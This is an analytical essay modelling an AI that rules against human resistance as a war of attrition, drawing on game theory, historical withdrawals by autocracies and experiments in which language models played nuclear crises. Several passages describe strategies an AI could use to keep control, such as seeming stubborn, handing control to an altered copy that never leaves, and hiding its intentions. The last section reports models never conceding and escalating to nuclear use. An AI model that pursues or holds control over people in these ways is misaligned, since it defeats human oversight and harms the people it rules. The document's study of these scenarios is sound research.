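A war of attrition is a contest in which both sides use up resources for as long as it lasts, and the first to quit loses the prize. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist Maynard Smith (1974) used this model to explain how animals can settle disputes without fighting. Two animals display at each other, and the one that stays longer wins.

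No fixed staying time is stable in this contest. If every animal stayed for ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would always win. If every animal stayed so long that the cost exceeded half the value of the prize, one that left immediately would do better. Maynard Smith showed that a stable strategy is to stay for a random time, with the same chance of quitting at every moment.

The prize in a war of attrition is the difference in value between winning and losing. A bird that loses a territory can still breed somewhere worse, so it loses only the difference in value between the two places. For an AI, the prize is *V* − *W*, the value of secure control minus the retreat value.

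To find how often each side quits, consider an AI deciding whether to stay for another month. It pays its monthly cost and wins the prize if people quit during that month. If the expected gain is larger than the cost, the AI will certainly stay, and people facing an AI that is certain to stay should quit at once. If the expected gain is smaller, the AI should quit. The war can continue with an uncertain outcome only if the two are equal, and the same is true for people. This gives two conditions:

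- People's quitting rate = the AI's monthly cost / the AI's prize
- The AI's quitting rate = people's monthly cost / people's prize

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to the AI and 100 to people, and each month of the contest costs the AI 5 and people 2. People quit at a rate of 0.5% a month and the AI at 2%. The AI therefore has an 80% chance of quitting first, although it has more at stake relative to its costs.

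The average war lasts 40 months, and neither side expects to gain anything from it. The AI has a 20% chance of winning 1,000, which is worth 200, but it also loses 200 over 40 months of fighting. People have an 80% chance of winning 100, which is worth 80, and they lose 80 over the same period.

### Why theorists distrust this result

In this equilibrium, a more valuable prize makes the AI more likely to lose. If its prize rose to 10,000, the AI would still quit at 2% a month, but resisters would quit at only 0.05%, so the AI would lose about 98% of the time. Resisters would also reduce their own chances by doing more damage. If they doubled the AI's costs, they would quit twice as fast, and their chance of winning would fall from 80% to 67%.

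The weaker side wins more often in this model because each side has to quit at a rate that keeps the other undecided about whether to quit. An AI with a larger prize will fight on for a smaller chance of victory, so people have to quit more slowly to keep it undecided. Nothing in the model explains why people would choose that rate. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls the predicted advantage for the weaker side implausible.

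*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that there are always some other equilibria with one-sided outcomes. If people are certain that the AI will never leave, they should quit immediately, and the AI should do the same if it is certain that people never will. In either case, the side that stays never has to carry out its threat to fight forever, so it can make the threat without bearing the costs of a long fight.

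Maynard Smith suggested that a convention could decide who gives up first. If newcomers always gave way to occupants, animals could avoid long contests even if occupants were no stronger. But such a convention develops over many similar contests. A war between people and a ruling AI might have no precedent, and the two sides could disagree about which of them was the occupant.

### Small doubts about whether a side will ever quit

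One way to choose between these equilibria is to allow a small chance that each side is stubborn and will never quit. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, found that this can leave only one equilibrium, in which the weaker side concedes immediately. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, developed the idea into a theory of bargaining in which some bargainers always insist on a fixed share and ordinary bargainers imitate them.

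In the example, the AI's overall quitting rate is 2% a month, so each month it stays is evidence that it is stubborn. People's rate is only 0.5%, so a month of holding out is weaker evidence that they are stubborn. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being stubborn, the AI would need about 230 months to convince people that it would never leave, and people would need about 921 months to convince the AI that they would never give up.

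Once people were sure that the AI was stubborn, they would quit. As that point approached, an ordinary AI would therefore wait instead of quitting, and people would have no reason to keep fighting until then. Abreu and Gul show that both sides must become certain at the same time that the other is stubborn. This requires the side that builds its reputation more slowly to quit at the start with some probability. If it doesn't quit then, it is much more likely to be stubborn, so both sides can reach certainty together.

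Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on this theory, gives the formula. The weaker side quits immediately with probability

1 − *z*ᵂ × (*z*ˢ)^(−*h*ᵂ/*h*ˢ)

where *z*ᵂ and *z*ˢ are the chances that the weaker and stronger sides are stubborn, and *h*ᵂ and *h*ˢ are their quitting rates. In the example, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.25), or about 97%. A 1% doubt about each side has turned people's 80% chance of winning into a 97% chance of giving up on the first day.

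The doubts also mean that resisters gain by raising the AI's costs:

| AI's monthly cost | Chance that the AI quits first, without doubts | What happens at the start, with a 1% doubt about each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | People quit with 97% probability |
| 10 | 67% | People quit with 90% probability |
| 20 | 50% | Neither side quits immediately |
| 40 | 33% | The AI quits with 90% probability |

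The two sides are equally strong when the AI's monthly cost is 20, because each side's monthly cost is then 2% of its prize. If the AI's cost is higher, the AI is the weaker side.

People could also gain from a reputation for never giving up. At the original cost of 5, if the AI had a 1% chance of being stubborn, people would need about a 32% chance to match it. If their chance were 50%, the AI would need more than about 6% to remain the stronger side. If people might never quit and the AI certainly would eventually, the AI would have to quit at once. An AI might be in this position if everyone knew that it maximized expected value and had a safe refuge.

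But refusing to quit can be rational. An AI that profited from contested control would have no reason to leave, and an AI that expected deletion might not have one either. If people couldn't rule out these possibilities, they would have to allow for the chance that the AI would never leave. A safe refuge would therefore help people by reducing how much the AI had to gain from winning and by making it harder for the AI to seem like one that would never leave.

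Who quits first can depend more on how strong each side is believed to be than on how much it values the prize. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005), Myatt considers two sides that each know the value of the prize to themselves but not to the other. The side that seems weaker beforehand almost always quits at the start, even though it may value the prize more. Myatt gets this result by making a small change to the model in one of three ways, such as imposing a distant time limit. If the change is larger, the side that seems weaker quits quickly instead of instantly.

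According to *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), greater uncertainty about a side also tends to make it stronger, because relative strength depends on how likely each side is to value the prize extremely highly. This could favor an AI with unfamiliar goals. The long human record of fighting for self-rule gives some idea of what people will endure, but people might have no idea how much the AI values control.

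### When conditions change during the war

These theories explain why a side might quit immediately, but many wars last for years. Gieczewski shows how a long war can happen even when neither side has private information or is committed to never quitting. Both sides can see how the war is going, but neither can predict how it will change. Each side keeps fighting because the war might turn in its favor, and quits once conditions become bad enough.

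Suppose an index of conditions runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers better for people. People quit if it falls to 20, and the AI quits if it rises to 80. If the index moves up and down at random with no overall trend, each side has an even chance of winning when the index is at 50. If it falls to 35, people still have a 25% chance, which may be enough to keep them fighting.

A slow trend can greatly change each side's chance of winning. Suppose the index typically moves by about 5 points in a month, but also drifts half a point a month in the AI's favor. People's chance of winning from the midpoint then falls from 50% to about 23%. If they knew about the trend, they would also quit sooner, which would reduce their chance further.

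In Gieczewski's model, a larger prize or a lower cost makes a side more likely to win, as it does in the models with stubborn types. If conditions change extremely slowly, the stronger side wins immediately. The model assumes that an advantage doesn't tend to fade, which might not hold in a war against an AI, for example if each successful crackdown brought the resistance new recruits.

Better information wouldn't necessarily shorten such a war, because the two sides already agree about current conditions and each is waiting for them to shift in its favor. An AI that knew everything about the resistance could still fight for years and then leave because conditions had turned against it.

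### Giving up part of the prize

Gieczewski also considers contests in which a side can give up part of the prize and keep fighting over the rest. Doing so helps that side only if it reduces the opponent's reason to fight by more than it reduces its own. It never helps if the prize is a sum of money that both sides value equally, but it can help if each side values different parts of the prize.

If conditions change very slowly, the side whose monthly costs are a larger fraction of the prize's value to it quits. In the original example, those costs are 2% for people and 0.5% for the AI, so people quit. Suppose the prize consists of industry, worth 900 to the AI and 30 to people, and farmland, worth 100 to the AI and 70 to people. If people give up their claim to the industry and monthly costs stay the same, the AI's costs rise to 5% of the remaining prize's value and people's to only 2.9%,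 so the AI should give up the farmland.

The AI could use the same strategy to avoid full withdrawal. If resistance cost it 25 a month, or 2.5% of its prize, it would be the weaker side. Suppose it handed over a twentieth of its prize, in land worth 50 to it and 40 to people. The monthly cost would then be 2.6% of the remaining prize for the AI but 3.3% for people, so people would quit and the AI would keep the rest.

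If both sides can make concessions and value the parts very differently, then under a range of conditions the war ends immediately and each side gets the part it values more. This is probably the best case for a partial withdrawal. But each side must trust the other not to come back for more, and the farmland must not help people attack the industry. If the AI is also trying to seem stubborn, a concession could make it look weak.

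### Evidence from people and animals

A person playing for money is close to a unitary actor. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran wars of attrition and related contests with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim. In the live version, two players competed for 100 points, worth half a euro. Each paid a cost for every second until one of them pressed a button to quit. Players knew their own cost but only the range of the other's, which in one version was 2.2 to 4.4 points per second.

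In that version, the theory predicts that a player with a cost of 4 points per second should quit after about 5 seconds, and one with a cost of 3.3 after about 18. A player with a cost of 2.5 should hold out for about 65 seconds, even though that means spending 162 points on a prize of 100. The points already spent can't be recovered whether the player stays or quits, and the chance that the other player will quit soon can still justify staying one more second.

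Players with higher costs did quit sooner. But in the live contest, the limits players were willing to hold out to were about 18% lower than predicted, and total spending was about 21% lower. Players didn't get significantly closer to the prediction with practice. The results were similar when players got a new opponent every round, so cooperation between regular opponents doesn't seem to explain the early quitting. Players who had to choose their limit in advance came closer to the prediction. Hörisch and Kirchkamp don't know why, though they show that dislike of risk would make players quit earlier in both versions.

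The experiment supports the claim that costs alone can make a single decision-maker quit. It is much weaker evidence about an AI deciding whether to give up control, because the players were competing for half a euro and could quit safely.

In a laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's theory, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) introduced bargainers with fixed demands and found that participants imitated them.

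Animals also decide individually when to stop fighting, although natural selection has shaped how they do it. Biologists distinguish between self-assessment, in which an animal quits when it reaches its own cost limit, and mutual assessment, in which it quits when it judges that its rival is stronger. In both cases, fights last longer when the loser is stronger. The winner's strength makes little difference under self-assessment, but under mutual assessment a stronger winner makes fights shorter because the loser recognizes sooner that it is outmatched.

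Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, compared 36 species. They expected mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons, since it would save the weaker animal from serious injury, but in the 22 species with weapons the average pattern fitted self-assessment. Of the other 14, five appeared to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment and four neither. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied a similar test to 44 wars between pairs of states and found no sign of mutual assessment.

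Some animals may fight without assessing their rivals because they can't judge them well in the middle of a dangerous fight, or because they have too much to lose by leaving. In some fig wasps, males that lose rarely mate at all, and fights often end in death. Male damselflies that lose can look for another territory, and some damselfly species do assess their rivals. This fits the idea that contestants with poor prospects after retreating are harder to dislodge, but Massote and colleagues proposed the explanation about losses after seeing the results and lacked data on how losing affects lifetime breeding.

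If an AI behaved like a self-assessing animal, a show of strength wouldn't make it leave, and resisters would have to push it to its own limit. An expected-value maximizer should consider both its own costs and its rival's strength, but it might not show what it had concluded. Maynard Smith argued that an animal gains nothing by revealing how much longer it will stay, and cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

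### How long an AI could last

An AI would probably have several advantages in a contest of endurance, including patience. Abreu and Gul find that if stubborn types are very rare but make a wide range of demands, the two sides divide the prize in inverse proportion to how fast they discount the future. If the AI discounted the future by 1% a year and people by 4%, the AI would get about 80% of the prize, so patience alone would bring it a better settlement but not everything. An AI racing a rival, however, might be less patient than people.

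An AI also wouldn't get tired or grow old, but its equipment would wear out. This matters most if both sides can predict when the equipment will fail. In the original example, people would fight for up to 50 months, at a cost of 100, if victory were certain. If they knew that the AI would run out of working chips in 36 months, they would hold out at a cost of 72, and the AI would have no reason to keep fighting until then. High independence, including the ability to make its own chips, would remove this weakness.

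Copying would make the AI harder to wear down, because it could replace a destroyed copy without training a new one. The AI could also make itself stubborn in an unusual way, by handing control to a copy it had altered never to leave. People might be unable to check whether it had done this, but in the example even a 1% chance that it had was enough to make most of them give up. This would be risky for the AI, because if people were also stubborn, the altered copy would keep taking losses forever.

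Rapid growth could help the AI or weaken its reason to stay. If growth steadily reduced the damage resisters could do, it would act like the trend in Gieczewski's model and encourage people to quit early. But growth could also give the AI better opportunities elsewhere. If these reduced the difference in value between control and retreat from 1,000 to 200, a cost of 5 a month would be 2.5% of the prize. The AI would then be the weaker side, even if it was more powerful than before.

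### How long resisters could last

Resisters do get tired, and a predictable limit to their endurance would be disastrous for them. The AI in the example would fight for up to 200 months for a certain victory. If both sides knew that the resisters' supplies would run out after 60 months, the AI would hold out, and the resisters would have no reason to fight in the meantime. Resisters therefore have a strong reason to hide how long they can last.

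But a resistance can last longer than any of its members. If each month 1,000 people join and 2% of members drop out, membership settles at 50,000. If exhaustion doubles the dropout rate, membership settles at 25,000. An AI trying to outlast such a movement would need to know how many people were still willing to join, as well as how tired the current members were.

Turnover can also make a resistance more stubborn. Those most willing to compromise tend to leave first, so a growing share of those who remain won't compromise. This helps the resistance's reputation for holding out, but only if enough people remain to keep the AI's costs high.

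A unitary AI can decide to quit and then stop fighting everywhere. Resisters can't do this as easily, because some may keep fighting after their leaders give up. That makes endless resistance more believable and reduces what the AI can gain by outlasting or buying off the leaders. It also makes it harder for people to credibly promise that they will stop attacking if the AI leaves.

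## Whether governments without voters to answer to have withdrawn from costly wars

If rulers leave costly wars only when people at home turn against them, dictators should rarely leave one, because they can censor casualty figures, jail protesters and avoid real elections. The record of autocracies, meaning governments that voters can't remove, is therefore the closest historical test of whether costs can make a government withdraw without domestic pressure. The test is imperfect because dictators still need the support of generals and party officials.

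### Do democracies lose more often?

Much of the evidence that opposition at home makes states lose wars comes from studies of democracies alone. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, points out that such studies can't show how democracies compare with autocracies. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam both faced protests at home and failed, but they might have failed without the protests. To find out, we need to know how governments without free elections or a free press did in similar wars. If they failed just as often, voters are probably not the main reason strong states lose.

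*Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency* (Engelhardt 1992) compared 25 wars against insurgents since 1945. Five democracies achieved their original goals in 6 of 16 wars (37.5%), and five non-democracies did so in 3 of 9 (33%). Nine wars are too few to establish much, since one more success would have put the non-democracies ahead at 44%.

Lyall used a much longer record, covering insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, and addressed a second problem. Democracies typically choose to fight abroad as occupiers, while most autocracies face rebellions at home. Suppose every government loses half of its foreign occupations and a fifth of its wars at home. If occupations make up 80% of democracies' wars and 20% of autocracies' wars, democracies will lose 44% of the time and autocracies 26%. Democracies would look much weaker even though voters had no effect.

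Lyall addressed this problem with matching, which compares wars fought by democracies with wars fought by autocracies that were similar in other ways that could affect the result. He found no relationship between democracy and either how often states lost or how long their wars lasted.

The finding on length matters more here. If costly wars end because of voters, governments that answer to voters should end their wars sooner. Lyall found no sign that they do, though that doesn't prove there is no difference. Losing is also not the same as withdrawing. A regime fighting rebels in its own country usually has nowhere to withdraw to, which means that many of the autocratic wars can't show whether an autocrat would have left.

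In *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000*, Zhukov examines almost 200 insurgencies and finds that democracies were more likely to succeed against them. Whether the type of government was the best predictor of success depended on how strictly Zhukov defined success.

### How much cost each kind of government accepts

Democracies and autocracies can succeed in war at similar rates and still differ in how much cost they will endure. Suppose democracies leave a war when its running cost rises above 3, and autocracies when it rises above 6. Both would leave a war that cost 8 and stay in one that cost 2. They would behave differently only in wars that cost between 3 and 6. If few wars fell in that range, a study of outcomes would find almost no difference, even though voters had halved the cost at which a government leaves.

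Engelhardt's casualty figures suggest a difference of this kind. The democracies lost an average of about 550 soldiers in the wars they won or partly won, and about 12,700 in those they lost. Autocracies won three wars: the Soviet campaigns in the Baltic states and Ukraine, and the Chinese campaign in Tibet. In each, the winning side lost more soldiers than the democracies did in any of their wars except Algeria and the French and American wars in Vietnam. By 1968 Portugal, then a dictatorship, was spending 6% of its national income on its African wars, twice the share the United States was spending in Vietnam. Relative to population, Portugal's losses were five times as high as those of the United States.

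These comparisons don't isolate the effect of voters. The Soviet Union and China were fighting for territory they had annexed, so they probably had more at stake than democracies did in most of their wars. They also used mass deportation and killing to break the resistance, which made victory more likely. But the figures fit the view that rulers with a domestic audience withdraw at lower losses, and that rulers without one also withdraw if losses are high enough.

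### Which governments end up in these wars

A government that expects to do badly against insurgents has a reason to make a deal before the fighting starts. Getmansky argues in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* that this could hide democracy's effect on who wins. Getmansky compares this to testing vitamin C only on people already in hospital with flu. Even if the vitamin didn't change their chance of dying, it might have kept other people from catching flu or needing a hospital.

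Getmansky studied countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007 and counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, well below the usual civil war threshold of 1,000. Among similar countries, democracies were less likely to face an insurgency but no more or less likely to win one. Before Getmansky matched similar countries, democracies had appeared less likely to win, which is the kind of misleading result Lyall warned about.

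Two features of democracy might matter for different reasons. The first is that a leader who depends on many supporters has to please them with things everyone can use, such as roads and schools, which may leave fewer people willing to rebel. Governments with such leaders were about half as likely to face a new insurgency in a given year. The second is the power of parliaments and courts to restrain a leader, which is closer to what Mack and Merom had in mind. If such restraints made governments give up easily, restrained leaders should lose more often or take care to avoid insurgencies. Getmansky found no evidence of either.

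This directly challenges the idea that opposition inside the government decides these wars. But Getmansky left out governments that intervened in someone else's insurgency, as the United States did in Vietnam, and those are the wars a ruler can most easily leave. Matching also removed the United States entirely from the main test of how insurgencies start, along with most years of the Soviet Union and China, because no country with the opposite kind of government was similar enough. We can therefore learn little from the results about very powerful states, which are the closest comparison to an AI that people can't defeat.

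Because of selection, the outcomes of long wars also can't show on their own that voters forced democracies to withdraw. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) starts from the observation that democracies seem less likely to win the longer a war lasts, and considers two opposing mechanisms besides selection that might explain it. Voters losing patience would produce this pattern, but so would leaders carefully choosing easy wars. Such leaders would win most of their wars quickly, and the ones that dragged on would be those they had misjudged.

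### Other reasons strong states lose

Some explanations of why strong states lose small wars give voters a smaller role. Arreguín-Toft argues that the stronger side usually wins when both sides fight in the same way and often loses when they don't, for example when it sends a conventional army against guerrillas. Mismatched wars tend to last longer, which gives political trouble at home more time to build up. Domestic politics can still end the war in this account, but the choice of strategy determines whether the war lasts long enough for that to happen.

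Patricia Sullivan, in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), looks instead at what the strong state wants. A strong state can achieve some aims by force alone, such as seizing land, but others require the opponent to cooperate, such as making people obey a government they hate. Success in those cases depends on how much suffering the opponent will accept, which is hard to know in advance. Sullivan argues that strong states are therefore more likely to underestimate what these wars will cost, and to withdraw when they find out.

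This mechanism doesn't require a domestic audience. It resembles the earlier example of a ruler that keeps fighting until it learns that the resistance is strong. It also suggests that an AI would be most likely to misjudge a war if it needed people to run its factories, because it would then depend on their cooperation, and so on their willingness to suffer. A highly independent AI might only need to keep people away from its machines, which it could do by force.

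### Four autocracies that withdrew

Statistics on winning and losing don't show how a government decided to leave. Four wars in which autocracies withdrew give a closer view.

**The Soviet Union in Afghanistan.** Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and about 100,000 were there for most of the next nine years. Leonid Brezhnev, who started the war, and two successors had died by the time Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985. Gorbachev gave the army more time to win, then in November 1986 persuaded the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, to aim to leave within two years. The chief of the general staff told the meeting that Soviet soldiers had been everywhere in the country, but the rebels came back whenever the soldiers moved on. The war also hindered better relations with the United States and China, which Gorbachev wanted partly to reduce arms spending.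 The last troops left in February 1989.

No revolt or election forced Gorbachev to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan, but he wasn't completely cut off from public feeling. In 1985 he had read to the Politburo from letters about the war, some of them from soldiers' mothers.

Outsiders found it hard to tell what the Soviet leaders were thinking. Engelhardt quotes the military analyst David Isby, who suggested in 1987 that they might be satisfied with how the war was going. By then the Politburo had already decided to withdraw. Resisters could misread a ruling AI in the same way, and stop resisting when it was about to give up control.

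The withdrawal also did not end Soviet involvement, since the Soviet Union kept arming and funding the Afghan government, which survived until 1992. Engelhardt still counts the war as a failure because it was very costly and damaged Soviet foreign policy.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent troops to Yemen in 1962 to defend a new republic against royalists backed by Saudi Arabia. The force grew to about 70,000, and thousands of Egyptians died. Nasser agreed in 1965 to withdraw, but the peace talks collapsed. In February 1966, Britain announced that it would leave its base in neighboring Aden by 1968. This made staying more attractive to Nasser, who wanted influence in Aden, so he pulled his troops back to a smaller area and prepared for a long stay.

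In June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt in six days and occupied the Sinai peninsula. Egypt now needed its soldiers at home and had lost the income from the Suez Canal. At a summit in August, Nasser agreed with the Saudi king to leave Yemen, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya promised Egypt yearly payments to make up for its losses in the war with Israel. The troops were gone by the end of the year. In terms of the withdrawal rule, the best alternative use of Egypt's army had become much more valuable, and peace with the Saudis would also bring payments.

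Nasser both started and ended the war, so a change of leader can't explain the withdrawal. But the defeat by Israel had shaken his government. Nasser had offered to resign in June, and his most powerful rival, Abdel Hakim Amer, had lost command of the armed forces.

**Vietnam in Cambodia.** Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, overthrew the Khmer Rouge and installed a friendly government. Because of the occupation, Vietnam lost Western aid and trade and remained in conflict with China. Vietnam depended heavily on Soviet money, and by the mid-1980s its economy was in crisis. In August 1985, it promised to have its troops out by 1990. The party leader Le Duan died the following July, and a party congress in December chose a new leader and began market reforms. Soviet support was also becoming less certain, because Gorbachev wanted to improve relations with China. Vietnam announced its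 last troop withdrawal in September 1989, a year ahead of its deadline.

The new leadership probably made withdrawal faster and more certain, but Vietnam had promised to withdraw before the leadership changed. Vietnam also had less to lose by leaving than in 1979, because the government it had installed in Cambodia now had its own army. That government stayed in power, and the Khmer Rouge never returned to the capital.

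**Portugal in Africa.** Portugal fought rebels in Angola from 1961, in Guinea from 1963 and in Mozambique from 1964. When António Salazar, the dictator who began these wars, fell ill in 1968, Marcelo Caetano took over and kept fighting, although the cost had already been heavy for years. In April 1974, army officers overthrew the government. The new president, General António de Spínola, at first hoped to keep the colonies in a federation, but the younger officers who had organized the coup pushed for independence. Guinea became independent that September, and Mozambique and Angola the following year.

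Portugal best supports the view that costs matter only through politics. Engelhardt concludes that the costs of its African wars may not have changed the leaders' decisions at all, but that they destroyed loyalty to the regime. Veterans of those wars led the coup against it.

Caetano also had a strategic reason to stay. In 1972 he told Spínola, then governor of Guinea, that he would rather suffer a military defeat there than negotiate with the rebels, because a deal would weaken Portugal's position in its other colonies. An AI facing resistance in many places could reason the same way. If leaving one territory would encourage resistance in ten others, the AI would leave only if the damage from staying outweighed the extra trouble in all ten.

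| War | Who decided to leave | What changed the calculation | New leader first? | Revolt first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | Gorbachev and the Politburo | No prospect of victory, and the war blocked other aims | Yes | No |
| Egypt in Yemen | Nasser | Defeat by Israel, lost income and a deal with Saudi Arabia | No | No |
| Vietnam in Cambodia | Communist Party leadership | Economic crisis, isolation and less certain Soviet support | After the first promise to leave | No |
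| Portugal in Africa | Officers who seized power | The army would no longer fight for the old policy | Yes | Yes |

In three of the four cases, the ruler decided to withdraw without a revolt or an election. This is enough to reject the claim that autocracies withdraw only if someone overthrows the ruler. But the four cases can't show how often autocracies withdraw, because all of them ended in withdrawal. Estimating that would also require counting the costly wars that autocrats kept fighting, including the three that Engelhardt records as victories.

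### What a new leader changes

The Soviet Union and Vietnam both completed their withdrawals under new leaders. One possible reason this would help is that a new leader could blame the old one for the decision to fight instead of having to defend it, which reduces the risk of punishment that Goemans described. An expected-value maximizer wouldn't need replacing for this reason, since it has no reputation at home to protect.

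The other possibility is that the new leader has different goals. Gorbachev cared more about reform and better relations with the West than Brezhnev had, so the same war did more damage to what the Soviet leader valued. An AI with stable goals would not change in this way. If the Soviet Union left Afghanistan because its leader's goals had changed, the withdrawal is poor evidence that costs alone would make an AI give up control.

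We can't separate the two explanations in the Soviet case, because Gorbachev both brought new goals and had no need to defend the invasion. Egypt is more useful, because the same leader reversed his own policy once his circumstances changed. In Portugal, by contrast, Caetano was also a new leader and could have blamed Salazar for the wars, but he continued them for almost six years.

### How unitary is a dictatorship?

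Every autocrat depends on people who could withdraw their support. Gorbachev needed the Politburo, Nasser needed the army, and Caetano lost power because the army stopped obeying. Studies that compare democracies with autocracies therefore compare governments with large domestic audiences to governments with small ones, and their data include no government without a domestic audience.

This weakens Lyall's result as evidence about an AI. Suppose rulers leave costly wars only when someone at home can punish them for staying, and a dozen generals can do this as effectively as ten million voters. Democracies and autocracies would then withdraw equally often, as Lyall's findings suggest they might, but a ruler with no audience would never withdraw. Withdrawal rates would also be equal if audiences made no difference and all rulers simply weighed costs against benefits, so we can't tell from Lyall's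 comparison which explanation is right.

The individual cases are a little more informative because they show how costs reached the person making the decision. In Portugal, soldiers refused to go on, which couldn't happen inside a unitary AI. Egypt suddenly needed the troops it had in Yemen to face Israel, and its government was short of money. Nasser would have had to deal with both problems even if every Egyptian had been loyal. Vietnam's shortage of aid and trade was the same kind of problem. Costs that take away resources a ruler needs for something else are more likely to affect an AI than costs that mainly make people angry.

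But even a shortage of money is partly a political problem, because a government without money may fear unrest or be unable to pay the soldiers who protect it. Historians can rarely measure how much of the pressure on a ruler came from these fears and how much from the loss of the resources themselves.

### Macmillan's profit and loss account

British government papers show what happened when officials tried to work out whether each colony was worth keeping. But Britain was a democracy, so its withdrawal from empire can't show what a ruler without voters would do.

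Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957, soon after the failed attempt to retake the Suez Canal exposed Britain's financial and military weakness. Later that month, he asked Lord Salisbury, who chaired the Cabinet's Colonial Policy Committee, for "something like a profit and loss account for each of our Colonial possessions", according to *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* (2022), a history of the review that followed. Macmillan wanted to know whether Britain would gain or lose financially if each colony left. Officials were to weigh this against political and strategic considerations and, if possible, estimate the overall advantage of keeping or losing each territory. He also asked which colonies would soon be ready for independence, or would demand it so strongly that Britain couldn't refuse.

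Finlayson (2002), in *The Cabinet Committee System and the Development of British Colonial Policy, 1951-1964*, describes the papers officials put together. The Colonial Office wrote one with details of each territory and another on Britain's political, constitutional and economic responsibilities. A third covered the colonies' trade and payments with the rest of the world, their sterling holdings, and the aid they received from Britain. Officials then added their own general paper, which Finlayson sees as an attempt to promote their views.

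The colonies' costs and benefits to Britain were hard to weigh. Britain spent more than £50 million a year on developing the colonies, but they paid for about five-sixths of their development through taxes and loans. Much of the money went to British firms and experts, and the colonies' deposits supported the pound. But Britain also had to count what it might spend on policing and defending the colonies, including against their own independence movements.

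The Treasury concluded that the economic considerations were "evenly matched" and unlikely to settle the matter by themselves. It thought that leaving early could do some damage, but that holding on for selfish reasons after a colony was ready for independence would be far more dangerous to British interests than a friendly separation like those of Ghana and Malaya.

The withdrawal rule treats the value of retreat as fixed, but that value falls over time if people grow more hostile the longer a ruler stays. In the earlier example, a ruler that could get 30 by leaving had a breaking cost of about 2.1. If years of conflict cut the value of leaving to 15, the breaking cost would rise to about 3.5, and the ruler would be harder to dislodge. A ruler that foresaw this would have a reason to leave early, perhaps before any fighting.

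The main report, in September 1957, recommended caution. It predicted that Nigeria, the Central African Federation, a West Indian federation and possibly Singapore would become independent within ten years. Fourteen territories, again including Singapore, would probably move toward internal self-government, and the rest showed no sign of pressing for major change. The report warned that Britain would get no credit for creating weak and unstable countries, and that leaving too soon would add to the world's areas of "stress and discontent".

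Events moved much faster, and ten of the fourteen territories were independent within ten years, including Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. Finlayson criticizes the report for assuming that Britain could control the pace, although officials had warned in 1954 that its control was limited. The report also did not account for how one colony's progress would encourage its neighbors to demand the same. An AI that judged each territory separately could make this mistake, and so could resisters who looked only at the damage they did in their own region.

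It is uncertain how much the accounts influenced policy. *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* suggests that Macmillan had already decided to speed up decolonization and wanted a review that would provide political cover. He did little with it for 18 months, and moved faster only after winning the 1959 election and appointing a more radical colonial secretary, Iain Macleod. Finlayson finds no planned process of decolonization and considers the official timetables of little value. The wrong forecasts fit Finlayson's view better, but on either view it is unlikely that Britain added up the figures and left because of the total. The total was close to zero, and the decision depended on politics, strategy and the strength of nationalist movements.

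Costs contributed more directly to Britain's withdrawal from Aden, though again alongside other pressures. In 1964 ministers agreed to grant independence to the surrounding federation in 1968, but hoped to keep the military base. Officials planning for the longer term assumed that Arab nationalism would force Britain out of the base by 1970. They also noted that leaving would be expensive at first, because Britain would have to spend considerably more in the region to reassure local rulers and prevent a collapse. Such expenses reduce what a government gains by withdrawing.

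Britain left Aden completely in November 1967, after losing 57 soldiers in the fighting. Engelhardt attributes the withdrawal to Britain's general economic problems rather than to the cost of the conflict. The insurgents had done much less damage than the rebels in Algeria, but Britain could no longer afford everything it was trying to do abroad. An AI that ran short of resources for reasons unconnected with the resistance might likewise give up a territory where the resistance was doing it fairly little damage.

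## How current AI systems behave when a campaign is failing

The case for withdrawal assumes an AI that compares fighting on with leaving and picks whichever has the higher expected value. The history of governments can't show whether real AI systems decide this way. Researchers have begun to test this by putting language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, in charge of projects and conflicts that are going badly. The models cut their losses quickly in some tests and never gave ground in others.

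### Nuclear crises without a concession

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose from the same 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

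Eight of the 30 actions were concessions. The mildest was a symbolic gesture of restraint, and others included proposing a ceasefire and pulling back from forward positions. No model chose any of the eight in any game. The closest any model came was returning all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. That wasn't always a retreat, since Claude opened one game with it and went on to win.

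Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they also escalated. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after only 27% of the 285 explicit threats.

### Whether refusing to concede was a mistake

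Payne suggests models may learn escalation more easily than surrender, or may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, whose team saw similar escalation in older models, suspects the training data is the cause. Her team thinks existing writing covers conflicts in much more detail than crises that ended peacefully, The Decoder reports.

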